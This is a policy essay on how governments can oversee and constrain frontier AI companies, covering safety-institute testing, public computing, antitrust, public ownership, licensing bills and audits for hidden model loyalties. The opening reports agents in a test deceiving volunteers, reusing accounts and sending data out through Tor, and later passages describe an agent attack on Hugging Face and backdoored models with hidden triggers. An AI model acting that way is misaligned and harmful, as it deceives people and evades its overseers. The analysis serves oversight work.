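Mythos 5 looks far worse than the others, but the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had set up. A single agent also took most of the 17 actions during one long effort. The 44 clean runs don't prove that the remaining models are safe. If all five misbehaved in 6 per cent of runs, there would still be about a 7 per cent chance of seeing no incident in 44.

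The institute was partly to blame, because it had given the agents open internet access by default, had not told them to leave outsiders alone, and had no system for monitoring the tests in real time. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.

AISI did notice the agent's actions quickly. They began on 25 July, and on 28 July AISI's security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Anthropic took at least 12 weeks to discover the earliest of its own models' break-ins. But AISI was partly lucky, because it might have taken much longer to notice if the agent hadn't used Tor.

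*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) objects that this kind of testing assumes officials can specify a system's risks in advance. In the accident, AISI had not expected an agent to deceive volunteers, so its test plan missed the danger. It still saw the behaviour because it was running the test itself and kept the records. A government can't write a test for every danger, but it is more likely to come across an unexpected one if it works with the models every day.

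#### The Kimi K3 assessment

The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model, was more orderly. The two institutes published it on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot planned to publish the parameters. This gave defenders a short warning before anyone could download the model.

The exploit test used 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Models earned credit for each stage of an attack, from crashing the program to taking control of it. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, but never reached the last stage.

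The other test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to get through. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, and the average number of steps it completed is more informative. On average, it got six steps further than GLM-5.2 but fell well short of the best American models.

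CAISI (2026) cautions that the network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and that its designers had built in a way through. The result is therefore better evidence about a small company with weak security than about a well-guarded bank. The assessment also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, which matters more for an open-weight model because its developer can't correct copies that people have already downloaded.

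#### Access and secrecy

A company that dislikes AISI's findings can stop inviting it to test models, which gives AISI a reason to be tactful in public. But companies also benefit from inviting it, because it finds flaws that criminals might otherwise find first. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get Mythos for safety testing, and it published results six days after Anthropic announced the model. However, its researchers don't receive information about how the companies train their models, and it shares much of its own research only with certain agencies and companies.

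The US government has restricted what the testers may tell the public. The executive order of 2 June moved tests of hacking ability into a classified process and let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. After reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing, a letter of 26 June from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to let it continue. The Kimi K3 assessment still appeared in July. It may have been easier to publish than most, since it showed a Chinese model trailing American ones.

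CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that in August the White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not publish it. Some secrecy is reasonable, because detailed results can show an attacker which model to use and how. But if only the executive sees the results, legislators can't tell whether it has ignored a warning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people shouldn't have to accept AI's most consequential outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence", and that argument could also apply to the government's tests.

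The American centre has also lost much of its independence. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. His successor resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent leader since. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, AP reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Because both could be right, it matters whether people outside the centre and the White House can see the findings.

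### Computers that can run models

A laboratory that rents a model over the internet can use it only on the provider's terms. The Kimi K3 testers could run only some of their usual tests because of how the model was hosted. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, but Moonshot had not yet published its parameters. A government that has a model's parameters and its own computers can alter the model and keep its test questions secret from the developer.

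A government needs a fair amount of hardware to run capable AI models itself. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips working together to serve Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that equipping a country to run capable models for its ministries and essential services could cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. This hardware alone wouldn't give officials access to closed models.

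Public computing programmes are growing, but they are still small beside the largest private data centres.

| Programme | Scale | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | about 5 megawatts | running |
| EU gigafactories | four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each | planned |
| US National AI Research Resource | $2.6 billion over six years, by a 2023 estimate | pilot since January 2024 |
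| CalCompute, California | not yet decided | plan due by 1 January 2027 |
| Colossus 2, a private data centre | about 550,000 chips | running |

Even five gigafactories would together have fewer chips than Colossus 2, which Elon Musk's SpaceXAI owns and has a stated plan to expand to a million chips. Britain's public AI computing power grew about tenfold in a year, from 2 to 21 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). But Woodward and Rogoyski calculate that a single cluster for training frontier models uses 25 to 35 times as much electricity as Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer.

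The two American programmes are meant mainly for researchers. The National AI Research Resource gives them time on government computers and on services donated by companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Its full cost is estimated at $2.6 billion, about a fifteenth of Woodward and Rogoyski's figure for a one-gigawatt AI data centre. SB 53 calls for CalCompute, a public cloud service, preferably within the University of California, but that part of the law applies only if the legislature funds it.

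Public computers could also strengthen a ruler who wants to use AI against the public. Giving universities control of some of them, as California intends, reduces that danger a little and lets people outside the executive branch check what companies and officials claim. This helps less as public computers do more work for the police and the army.

### Training a frontier model

A government that trained its own frontier model would know exactly what had gone into it, and no company or foreign government could take the model away. But officials would learn very little from it about what OpenAI or Anthropic had built in private, so training one would do more to reduce the government's dependence on outside suppliers than to improve its knowledge of what AI companies are building.

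The Swiss model Apertus is a good example of what public institutions can already do. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released it in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, and published its parameters, its code and documentation of its training data. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that models read. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token, so the total was about:

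6 × (70 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 6 × 10<sup>24</sup>

Apertus was trained with less computing power than the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and about a sixteenth of the threshold in the American laws. Kimi K3 has 40 times as many parameters as Apertus. Outsiders can see almost everything about how Apertus was made, but it is too small to be the kind of model that worries them. A British consortium is building a national open-weight model on the Isambard-AI supercomputer and planned to release it in late 2026.

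#### Why the frontier is out of reach for most countries

Woodward and Rogoyski think that only the United States and China are on a credible path to independent frontier AI. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs as much power as a small city, and new power supplies take years to build. The researchers who know how to train the best models are scarce, and much of what they know comes from working in the leading laboratories, so a country can't simply buy it. Even the two leading countries depend on others, because the most advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan that use Dutch machines.

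The cost also keeps rising. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of a frontier training run has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result about every eight months, which is a gain of about 2.8-fold a year. Together, these make the effective scale of the best models grow about 6.8-fold a year. A country that spends a fraction *f* of the leader's budget would then be behind by:

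log(1/*f*) / log(6.8) years

A country with a tenth of the leader's budget would be about 14 months behind, and one with a hundredth would be about 29 months behind. If a country's budget stayed the same while the leader's kept growing, the country would fall more than five months further behind every year. Cheaper chips would shorten these delays somewhat. But the calculation optimistically assumes that the country learns about every improvement as soon as the leader does.

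This fits Woodward and Rogoyski's conclusion that a determined state can always build last year's model. Such a model may be adequate for reading documents or sorting security alerts, but it is less reassuring as a defense against an attacker who has a newer one.

Money doesn't remove a government's dependence on American technology either. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024, at home and abroad, and has produced its own open-weight models, Falcon. But it still relies on American chips, and to get them it accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Across the national programmes that the Center for a New American Security tracks, about 70 per cent of projects have a foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners are American.

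### A layered strategy for dependent states

Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that dependent states stop trying to match the frontier and combine several cheaper protections. The most important is a fallback that works without anyone else's permission. They want essential services to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably one from each of the two home states, and to keep an open-weight model ready on domestic computers. Governments should store the model's parameters themselves, because a foreign government could close a download site as easily as a company can withdraw a service. They should also practise switching to the fallback, so that another withdrawal like the one in June 2026 would make services worse without stopping them.

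Using both Chinese and American suppliers protects a country against either government acting alone, but it would be hard to persuade an ally of the United States to do this. Washington has already made limits on cooperation with China a condition of the United Arab Emirates' access to American technology. It has also reportedly considered restricting Chinese open-weight models, so a country that relied on one might displease the United States, which supplies its other AI.

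Woodward and Rogoyski's strategy also calls for dependent states to seek, through diplomacy, published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and a remedy if access ends. The two concede that such promises are never fully credible. The United States kept the ability to deny access to its GPS satellite navigation in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. A guarantee is worth more to a country that can manage for a while without access, so a country needs a fallback before it negotiates.

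Small countries can share the cost of computers through regional centres, and can adapt an open-weight model to their own language for a few million dollars. They also need to train people and persuade them to stay. Woodward and Rogoyski warn against spending so much on AI that a country neglects passwords, software updates and monitoring. They think a poor country almost certainly gains more protection today from ordinary security than from training a model.

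The United States has given its own agencies similar advice. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told national security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models from several suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems. Other countries all have fewer AI companies, so they have even more reason to be cautious about depending on one.

### The best value for visibility

A testing laboratory gives a government the most insight into AI models for the money. Hiring staff alone costs less, but they mostly learn what companies choose to tell them. Buying computers as well lets staff examine open-weight models freely, but this can cost more than the yearly budget of Britain's AISI. Training a frontier model costs billions and reveals little about other developers' models. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to do the work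 the US government has given it on AI readiness. That is about the price of one F-35A fighter jet, close to what Britain already spends on AISI, and less than OpenAI took in each day in the third quarter of 2026.

The biggest gap in a government laboratory's knowledge is models that their developers haven't disclosed. Hiring more testers wouldn't close that gap, but a legal right of access might, if it covered models that companies use only internally. No government yet has both AISI's experience and such a right. European law comes closest to granting one, although the AI Act exempts unreleased models.

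Congress could improve the American centre cheaply. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would write CAISI's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million, about a quarter of IFP's estimate. Writing the duties into law would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre or change its purpose, but no harder to ignore its findings. The bill faces the same January deadline as the other federal AI bills.

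## Limiting or sharing the companies' power directly

Officials can learn more about AI companies through disclosure laws and government laboratories, but company executives still decide what to build and who may use it. Other proposals would change who makes those decisions. Governments could break up or restrain the companies, take shares in them, or require permits for advanced AI work. They could also give rival institutions the same AI, or require limits, both within companies and in their models, that executives couldn't easily remove.

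### Antitrust and structural rules

People who fear that a few suppliers will have lasting power over AI often favour structural rules, which forbid a company to combine businesses that give it power over its competitors. Such a rule could bar any company that rents out AI computing power from also developing frontier models. Google does both, and it also supplies and invests in Anthropic, one of its main competitors. A fair-access duty, which is milder, would let Google keep both businesses but require it to offer other developers the same chips on the same terms as its own developers. Limits on cross-investment would stop suppliers from buying stakes in the developers that depend on them.

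Competition authorities have found some grounds for concern. According to Marciniak, the European Commission in 2024 identified key inputs, partnerships, cloud services and distribution as possible sources of market power in generative AI. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported that the partnerships Microsoft, Amazon and Google had formed with OpenAI and Anthropic required the developers to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services.

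Antitrust enforcement has been modest. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 that it couldn't review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. In September 2025 a US judge who had ruled Google's search monopoly illegal refused to make the company sell its Chrome browser. He banned exclusive distribution deals, including those for Google's Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. The case had taken nearly five years, while a typical leading AI model stays in first place for about seven weeks.

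Antitrust also addresses only part of the problem. Marciniak thinks the danger to people's rights is greatest when an important service comes from a company that is hard to replace, makes its decisions in secret and offers no effective way to challenge them. More competition makes a company easier to replace, but it doesn't make the company's decisions public or give people a way to challenge them.

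The best argument against limits on cross-investment is that they could reduce competition. Google can pay for its AI with advertising revenue, while OpenAI and Anthropic need outside capital, some of which comes from chipmakers and cloud companies. A ban on that money would hurt Google's challengers more than Google. Regulators could avoid this by allowing the investments but banning conditions that tie a developer to one supplier.

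### Public ownership

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants the public to own half of every large AI company. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax, payable in new shares, on companies whose AI business takes in more than $200 million a year. A company with a billion shares would issue another billion and give them to a federal fund, halving each existing shareholder's stake. If the company later sold shares to raise money, it would have to give the fund an equal number for free.

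This proposal is aimed at the slow route to corporate power, in which money that once went to wages goes to the owners of AI. It covers far more than model developers. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) expects it to apply to Nvidia, Dell and Tesla too, because the bill counts data centres, chips and advanced robotics as AI businesses. (The $1,000 would in fact be a yearly payment.)

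Companies would also have 90 days to separate their AI business from everything else. Google would have to split its AI from its advertising, but it could keep its AI data centres and its models together, since both count as AI. The bill therefore wouldn't separate cloud providers from model developers.

#### What the votes would change

A seven-member commission would cast the fund's votes and elect as many directors as its shares allowed. Anthropic shows how much this could matter. Its founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters. If the fund received the same proportion of every class of shares, the votes would change as follows:

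| Public stake | Founders' votes | Other shareholders' votes | Fund's votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or shares without votes | 50.1% | 49.9% | 0% |
| 1 per cent | 49.6% | 49.4% | 1% |
| 10 per cent | 45.1% | 44.9% | 10% |
| 50 per cent | about 25% | about 25% | 50% |

With half the votes, the fund could block any proposal that needed a majority, and could pass one with very few votes from other shareholders. Even 1 per cent would end the founders' majority. The founders' control therefore depends more on whether a public stake carries votes than on its size.

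Shareholders don't usually vote on whether to train a model, though, so the fund would have to act mainly through directors. At Anthropic, a separate trust elects most of the directors. The bill requires the fund to hold half of every class of shares. That might include any special shares that give the trust its power, but a court would probably have to decide.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes him as saying of AI that "the American people must have the ability to slow it down." Directors chosen by the fund could put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit, and other shareholders couldn't sue them for it. But the commission may not use its votes to coordinate how competing companies behave, so voting for a six-month pause at every company at once might break its own rules. Slowing down one company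 would be less likely to break them, but it would help that company's rivals.

#### Who would control the commission

The bill lets the president dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill, the Supreme Court ruled on a law that used the same words to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission. HR Dive reports that the Court found this protection unconstitutional by six votes to three. The law firm Gibson Dunn explains in *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* that Congress can't shield members of independent agencies from dismissal if they exercise executive power.

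Sanders's commission might qualify for an exception, because on the same day the Court upheld the independence of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). But a body that tells companies how to treat workers and protect the public looks more like a regulator than a central bank. Without an exception, a president could dismiss any commissioner who disobeyed, and so strongly influence half the votes at every large AI company.

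Congressional leaders would still draw up the lists from which the president chose replacements, and no party could hold more than four of the seven seats. These limits would constrain a president much less if the president's party led both chambers.

#### The money

Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay out 5 per cent a year, or $350 billion, which is slightly more than $1,000 for each American. He told the Associated Press that taxpayers wouldn't lose money if share prices fell (*Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*, 2026). The government would indeed have paid nothing for the shares, but the yearly payments would shrink.

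It's also unclear where the cash would come from. Under the bill, payments must not require the fund to sell its shares. If it never sold any, it would depend on dividends, which companies pay on every share, not only the government's. Anthropic would have to pay out nearly $88 billion a year to give all its shareholders a 5 per cent dividend at its first-day valuation of about $1.75 trillion. That is more than its annualised revenue of $68 billion, and it is still making operating losses. Profitable chipmakers could contribute more. If the fund sold shares instead, the public would gradually lose the votes that come with them.

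The payments would also give voters a reason to oppose regulation. If an order to halt a dangerous model cut the fund's value by 30 per cent, everyone's yearly payment would eventually fall by about $300. A government that depends on the companies' share price may itself hesitate to regulate them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, calls the bill "the most hideous form of crony capitalism" in Reason.

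#### Smaller stakes and the companies' own proposals

President Trump has also shown interest in a public stake, which he said "almost becomes a partnership with the American public". Vice President JD Vance said Trump would rather give people a share in AI companies than hand out cash, according to Tom's Hardware.

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". Sanders's bill quotes Anthropic as suggesting that a sovereign wealth fund could "shape the sector's behavior" as well as share its wealth, which implies some influence over companies, whereas OpenAI's phrase is about money. A fund that paid citizens but had no voting rights in the companies would spread the gains from AI and leave executives with all their present authority. The industry would accept such a fund more easily, but it would do nothing about secret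 loyalties or a hidden lead.

### Permits, bans and nationalisation

A permit requirement can stop a company before it trains a dangerous model, so it suits people who fear the fast route, in which a company secretly gains a decisive lead. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the best outline of its terms.

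The bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause all advanced development until the department was fully staffed and had set safety rules. "Advanced" would mean a model trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, the same threshold as in the EU's AI Act and a tenth of California's. The department's secretary would adjust the threshold every year to account for better algorithms.

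According to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, a permit system would follow. Companies would have to give the department complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres, which would make it much harder to hide a model used only inside the company. People who recklessly broke some of the rules could get up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a 10-year ban from the industry. Companies would risk a "corporate death penalty", meaning they would be forced to dissolve (MeriTalk, *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*).

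Descriptions of the ban differ on where superintelligence begins. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The Standard's definition is narrower, covering systems that surpass people in most fields. Officials would find either definition hard to apply because tests can't reliably show that a model lacks an ability.

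The pause might also prevent some safety work. The Standard reports that companies couldn't modify or fine-tune covered systems during it. A developer that found a dangerous flaw in a model already on sale might have to withdraw the model instead of retraining it. Because the pause would last until the department had its full staff, an administration could prolong it by leaving posts empty.

Critics most often object that the United States would fall behind. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but it can't bind a Chinese developer. The secretary would also answer to the president. An administration that tried to stop all military contractors from dealing with Anthropic could have used the secretary's power to stop Anthropic from training models at all.

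Some people at the companies support the ban anyway. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said the current path would most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity" (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause and for a ban on artificial superintelligence the day after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November (Tom's Hardware, *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*). To pass the bill, supporters would have to reintroduce it in January, win 60 votes in the Senate and overcome a likely veto from Trump, who ruled out mandatory licensing in June.

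#### Nationalisation

Under nationalisation, the government would own the leading developers or merge their work into a single public project. Chesterman compares this to Britain's takeover of India from the East India Company. Nationalisation would suit people who think only a state can legitimately control such a powerful technology.

It would also be expensive. Anthropic and OpenAI were together worth about $3 trillion in late 2026, more than half of what the US government collects in a year, and the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property. (Opponents of Sanders's stock tax would probably rely on the same clause.)

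The more serious objection is that nationalisation would put the best AI under the same authority as the army and the police. Forethought advises governments to avoid a single centralised project unless they need one to reduce other risks, and to design any such project so that nobody can use it to stage a coup. At present, a president who wants a model without limits can go to another supplier if one refuses, but each supplier can refuse. If there were a single national project, only its own staff could refuse.

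### Giving other institutions the same AI

Forethought recommends that developers share their most capable systems with several independent groups, so that executives and heads of state never have exclusive use of them. A congressional committee could use such a system to check a president's legal arguments, a court to examine evidence, and auditors to look for weaknesses in another company's model. Such access would have helped in the fictional case of Apex AI, where nobody outside the company could detect the bias in its advice.

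Access to the same model wouldn't guarantee Congress the same power as an AI company. If the company can run a million copies and a congressional committee can afford only a thousand, the company can still plan faster and search more systems for weaknesses. Congress would also need computers and trained staff.

Each additional user also makes theft or misuse more likely. Suppose every institution holding a copy of the model had a 1 per cent chance of losing it each year, independently of the others. With ten institutions, the chance of at least one loss would be about 10 per cent a year, and with a hundred it would be 63 per cent.

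A developer could reduce this danger by letting institutions use the model on the developer's servers. The parameters would stay in one place, but the developer could withdraw the service or perhaps see what legislators were asking. A law could guarantee access and forbid the developer from reading the questions, though somebody would have to check that the developer complied.

Open-weight release avoids this dependence because nobody can take the model back. That also makes it the riskiest way to share access, and users can remove the safeguards. A 2025 Senate bill reproduced on Congress.wiki treated open-source release as a form of deployment, so that rules on deploying advanced AI would apply before publication.

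Open release makes the most sense for models that are good enough to keep public services running but wouldn't help an attacker much. Access to the most dangerous models would have to stay limited, so it's important that the people with access don't all work for the same company or the same president.

### Limits inside the company and the model

Companies could also restrain their own leaders. Anthropic's trust can choose most of the company's directors, who can dismiss its chief executive. A nonprofit foundation oversees OpenAI's commercial business. These arrangements address Amodei's worry that ordinary corporate governance protects shareholders rather than the public.

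Such a check failed at OpenAI in November 2023, when the nonprofit board dismissed Altman. Nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him but couldn't run the company without its staff. Nvidia's board also came under outside pressure in 2026, and brought back Jensen Huang after Trump and Vance intervened. An independent board needs staff, investors and officials who will accept decisions they dislike.

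#### Rules that the models follow

If AI does more of a company's work, the rules the AI follows may matter more than the rules for the board. Forethought wants developers to write rules requiring their models to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. It also wants models that work on AI research to refuse to get around security or insert secret loyalties into AI systems.

Companies have adopted some of these rules. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks it to. OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, rules out mass surveillance and uses that would erode people's participation in civic life.

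The rules have two large gaps. First, Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models and says that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Those could include the systems an executive would most like to misuse. Second, the rules have to specify what happens when they conflict. Forethought imagines military robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but not told which comes first. Such robots might obey an illegal order.

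A company can also lose business over a refusal. The appeals court in Washington accepted that limits built into Claude could justify excluding it from military work. Forethought recommends that governments instead make obedience to the law a condition of every AI purchase. It also recommends that armed forces buy from several suppliers, and that no individual command enough military AI to stage a coup.

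#### Audits for secret loyalties

The companies write their own rules and do most of the checking themselves. Britain's AISI tests some safeguards when companies invite it. The auditors promised in the White House accord have no published instructions to look for secret loyalties.

Ordinary testing could easily miss a model's hidden goal. Researchers have built models that act on a hidden goal only when their input contains a trigger. If the trigger were ten words chosen at random from a list of 10,000, an auditor would have 10<sup>40</sup> possible phrases to test. Forethought therefore says that auditors should examine the training data and training code as well as the finished model, because the data might still contain the examples that taught the model to recognise its trigger.

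Nobody could read all the code at a company whose AI writes most of it. Auditors would need AI of their own, preferably from a competitor, because a model made by the company under audit might have the same hidden loyalty they were looking for. The auditors would also have to keep a record of who could change the model. Forethought wants security strong enough to stop even senior executives from tampering with models or using versions without safeguards. For example, the company could require two independent teams to approve any use of a version without safeguards.

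A leader planning to seize power might remove these protections first. Forethought concedes this but thinks one person could not remove some measures, such as government oversight. Rules that only the chief executive enforces do the least to stop that executive from seizing power.

### AI as a separate centre of power

Most of these proposals assume that AI gives power to whoever controls it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that some advanced systems now exercise power themselves by making important decisions, coordinating activity on a large scale and limiting people's choices with little human involvement. Their framework treats AI as a fourth actor in society, the "Digital Gorilla", alongside people, the state and enterprises. They don't claim that AI is conscious or should have legal rights.

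The framework covers five kinds of power: economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical. A system that decides who gets a loan has economic power, for instance, while one that chooses which news people see has power over what they know and believe. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues use the framework to examine how AI changes the balance of each kind of power among the four actors. They would then divide oversight among many institutions, as a federal constitution does, so that each actor could check the others.

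This is useful when responsibility is unclear. Suppose an agency buys a system that wrongly refuses people benefits. The agency may blame the supplier, the supplier may blame the agency's data, and possibly no official made the decision. Rules that cover only companies or only agencies could miss the problem. The attack on Hugging Face was a more extreme case, since hundreds of AI agents acted together without any human order.

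But a company that describes its AI as a separate actor could use that description to escape blame. OpenAI chose how to train those agents, gave them their task and could shut them down. A court can fine OpenAI, but not an agent. The framework is therefore more convincing as a way to find gaps in oversight than to assign guilt. Companies and agencies should remain responsible for the systems they run. The framework also relies on independent courts and divided government, so it offers little to people in China.

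### Who gains when the companies lose

If both of Sanders's bills became law, the president could choose the official who grants permits and might be able to dismiss the people who cast half the votes at each company. The president already leads the government that buys AI for the army. A company that refused an unlawful request from the president could lose its permit, its management and its largest contracts.

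Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026) points out that Russia has used its national wealth fund to pay for war, though it says anything that bad is unlikely in the United States. Norway's fund, one of Sanders's models, limits how much politicians can spend each year. No similar limit would stop an American president from using an AI fund's votes to reward friends and punish critics.

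States that depend on these companies would gain little, because Americans would receive the dividends and an American commission would cast the votes. A German hospital that lost access to a model would still have to appeal to the US government, which would have even more control over the supplier than it does now.

Releasing a model's weights openly would protect the hospital from both the company and Washington, but it would also give criminals a model that nobody could withdraw. A state that can't defend its networks might be safer with a few powerful suppliers than with thousands of anonymous users.

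Legislators could reduce the first danger by having different officials grant permits, control the public's shares, and decide what the army buys. They could reduce the second by sharing the most dangerous models only with a few institutions that don't answer to one another. These arrangements would be slow, and some of the institutions would disagree. In a crisis, a president would have a good excuse to discard them, so Congress would have to set them up before it created the new powers.
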